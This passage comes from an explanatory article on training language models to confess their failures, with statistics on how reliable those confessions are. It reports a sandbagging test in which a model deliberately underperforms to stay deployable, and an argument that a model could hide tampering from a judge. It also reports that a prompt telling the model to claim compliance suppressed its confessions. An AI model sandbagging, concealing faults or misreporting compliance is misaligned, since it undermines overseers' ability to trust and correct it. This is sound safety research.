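According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confession training took place 25% of the time, on different examples from those used to train answers. But both kinds of training change the same model, so honesty training could in theory make the answers worse, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. That paper's method puts the honest reporting in an adapter, a set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its answer.

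### What the 4.4% measures

The experiment tested the trained model in situations that were unlike its training and designed to provoke misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the work, describes 12 evaluations, which covered following instructions, resisting attempts to make the model break its rules, giving accurate information, and the impossible task of writing a script that takes essentially no time to run. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half of the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

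OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% across its evaluations, and defines a false negative as the model not complying and then not confessing. By that definition, the figure is a share of all runs, but Quartz reported it as the share of rule-breaking runs in which the model fails to confess.

If 40% of runs fail and 4.4% of all runs are unreported failures, then 11% of failures go unreported. The table applies the same 4.4% to other failure rates. A *clean report* lists no failures, and the last column assumes that the model never reports a failure that didn't happen.

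| Runs that fail | Failures not admitted | Clean reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 95% |
| 40% | 11% | 93% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 82% |

In the bottom row, the model reports nearly all of its failures, but its clean reports are the least reliable because so few of its answers are good. The 4.4% alone is therefore not enough to judge how reliable a clean report is.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives more detail for the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. These are shares of all runs:

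| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model did not admit about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of every 42.1). The four shares add up to 95.3%, and the summary includes no explanation for the remaining 4.7%.

### From a report to a probability

A confession contains verdicts rather than probabilities, but these counts can supply the probabilities. Of the runs with a clean report, the share without a hallucination was

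42.2 / (42.2 + 2.9) = 94%.

Before reading the model's report, a user would have put the chance that a run had no hallucination at 56%, the share of classified runs without one. That chance falls to 22% if the model confesses and rises to 94% if its report is clean. The 94% would drop to 85% if all the unexplained runs were hallucinations that the model didn't admit.

The rates of 94% and 22%, used as forecasts, have an AUROC of 0.86 and a skill score of about 0.52. The coding agents that reviewed their own patches had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. This comparison somewhat favors the confessions, because the forecasts are scored on the same runs they came from. The figures also pool five evaluations, so the confessions may partly reflect which evaluations were harder.

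In ordinary use, a model should hallucinate less often than in tests meant to make it hallucinate. Bayes' rule can adjust for this. In the tests, the model gave a clean report for 79% of the answers without a hallucination and 7% of those with one. If these rates stay the same, the probabilities are as follows:

| Answers that hallucinate | Chance of no hallucination after a clean report | Chance of no hallucination after a confession |
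|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 67% |
| 44% (as in the tests) | 94% | 22% |
| 80% | 74% | 5% |

VentureBeat suggests that a system could send an answer to a person whenever the model reports a violation in its confession. If 10% of answers failed, the person would read 28% of all answers and see 93% of the failures, and two thirds of the answers they read would be false alarms. That would be worth the effort, but the figures are probably optimistic, because failures that a test provokes may be more blatant than everyday ones and so easier for the model to detect.

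A report of no failures covers only the instructions the model listed. A rubric can leave out a requirement too, but here the model writes the list itself, so it may omit the same instruction it overlooked while answering. Requirements learned in training may be especially hard to list. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes training a model to avoid five ingredients when writing about food. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list its constraints, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. The model's reports on its own behaviour were still more accurate than a probe of its internal activations, so the problem was specific to listing the constraints.

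### What the training changed

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before any special training. To see what training added, Barak and colleagues had a judge sort confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run into five categories. The judge recorded whether each confession reported that the bad behaviour had caused the answer to fail an instruction, mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, expressed uncertainty, omitted the behaviour, or denied it.

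When the bad behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to list it as a failed instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training changed little when the behaviour hadn't occurred. Definite verdicts make the reports easier to use, because a user can act on them without deciding how much weight to give "unsure".

The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. The model learns from the prompt that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Its confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold. Whether that counts as a full confession depends on whether the specification is about the wrong answers or the motive.

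It is unclear whether training made the model more honest or just more thorough. The researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions and found none, so there may have been little dishonesty to correct. The judge used in training also tended to prefer longer confessions, which are more likely to mention any given fault. False confessions became slightly more common on some tests. As with the bug-seeking reviews of patches, extra admissions help a user only if they increase more for bad answers than for good ones.

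A confession may also miss problems that its form doesn't cover. The model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can reveal these. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, and measured how well it detected various properties of the model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also still work when the model writes no chain of thought.

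### Failures the model has not noticed

A model that treats a false statement as true won't report it as a mistake. OpenAI found that when a model didn't report a failure, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but for a user who relies on a report that lists no failures, an unnoticed failure does as much damage as a hidden one.

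Critics also object that the judge can verify an admission of a fault more easily than a report that nothing is wrong. An admission identifies the fault, so the judge only has to check that one. To verify a clean report, the judge has to look for every possible fault, which is as hard as checking the answer itself. If it misses a fault, it will reward a false report. Training therefore does the least to make clean reports accurate, although these are the reports users most want to trust.

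The same problem could also lead the judge to reward a model for hiding a fault it has noticed. Suppose the model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing this unaided, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model would score better on average by hiding the tampering.

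The researchers replied that a model can rarely be certain what the judge will miss, so admitting a fault is usually safer. They are also exploring judges that use more computation than the model, and heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. In the example above, the penalty for a concealed fault would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood admission. They add that a model can report a difficult judgement call without knowing how to resolve it. These measures could discourage concealment, but they affect unnoticed faults only if they lead the model to check its work more carefully.

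An independent, small-scale reproduction suggests that checking is very important. In it, Qwen3-8B, an open model, was trained to write five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The prompt also asked for each sentence's word count in brackets, because the model didn't learn to do this by itself. A smaller model judged the answers, while the reward for confessions came from a program that counted the words. After 100 training steps, only 10% of answers met the word counts, but the confessions had become more accurate.

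In a separate experiment, models without confession training had to number every word before writing their reports. This removed most of the false claims of compliance. Larger models also counted words more often without being told to. The incorrect reports therefore seem to have come mainly from models not checking, at least on a task where checking only requires counting. The objection about clean reports is strongest for tasks such as research plans, where no such procedure exists.

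The reproduction also tested whether the trained model would confess honestly under pressure to look good. It did when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, and when the prompt warned that failed answers would count against the model's score. But when the prompt told the model to always claim full compliance, the model confessed to only about 3% of its failures. A report of no failures is therefore very weak evidence of compliance if someone else may have written part of the prompt.

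### Uncertainty about simple instructions

Word counts are among the instructions that a short program can check. IFEval, a standard benchmark, has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of these instructions, such as a maximum length or a required format. These instructions are useful for testing confidence because there is little doubt about whether an answer followed them.

*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several confidence measures on small models. On IFEval, the AUROCs were close to 0.5, or chance. Probes of the models' internal activations did better when the errors were obvious, but their AUROCs fell below 0.60 when the errors were subtle. These models are now old, and GPT-5's confessions suggest that larger models can do much better, at least when they write a report on each instruction.

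Newer models follow such instructions far more often, but small changes to a request can still make them fail. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten related versions of each IFEval prompt. Some versions reword the prompt, some add a harmless extra instruction, and some change a detail such as the required number of words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions for only about 78% of them. If failures were independent and occurred at the original rate, the figure would have been 66%, which suggests that failures cluster on particular requests. A good confidence measure could therefore learn to recognise the risky ones.

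So far, checking answers has worked better than predicting failures. Dong and colleagues compared methods based on prediction, further training and extra computation. The most effective method was to generate several answers and reject the unsuitable ones. It made the small model Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B.

The wording of an instruction also affects how often models follow it, and therefore how informative a model's report that it had no failures is. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested six models on an instruction to use a keyword exactly once. They complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was positive, 55.3% when it was negative and 44.3% when it told them what to avoid. The effect was smaller for an instruction to write between 8 and 12 words, where compliance ranged from 89.4% to 80.6%.

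If a model's reports on the keyword instruction were as accurate as GPT-5's reports on hallucination, a clean report would justify about 98% confidence with the positive wording and 90% with the "avoid" wording. A user who applied the 98% figure to the "avoid" wording would expect 2% of the answers with clean reports to break the instruction, but 10% would break it.
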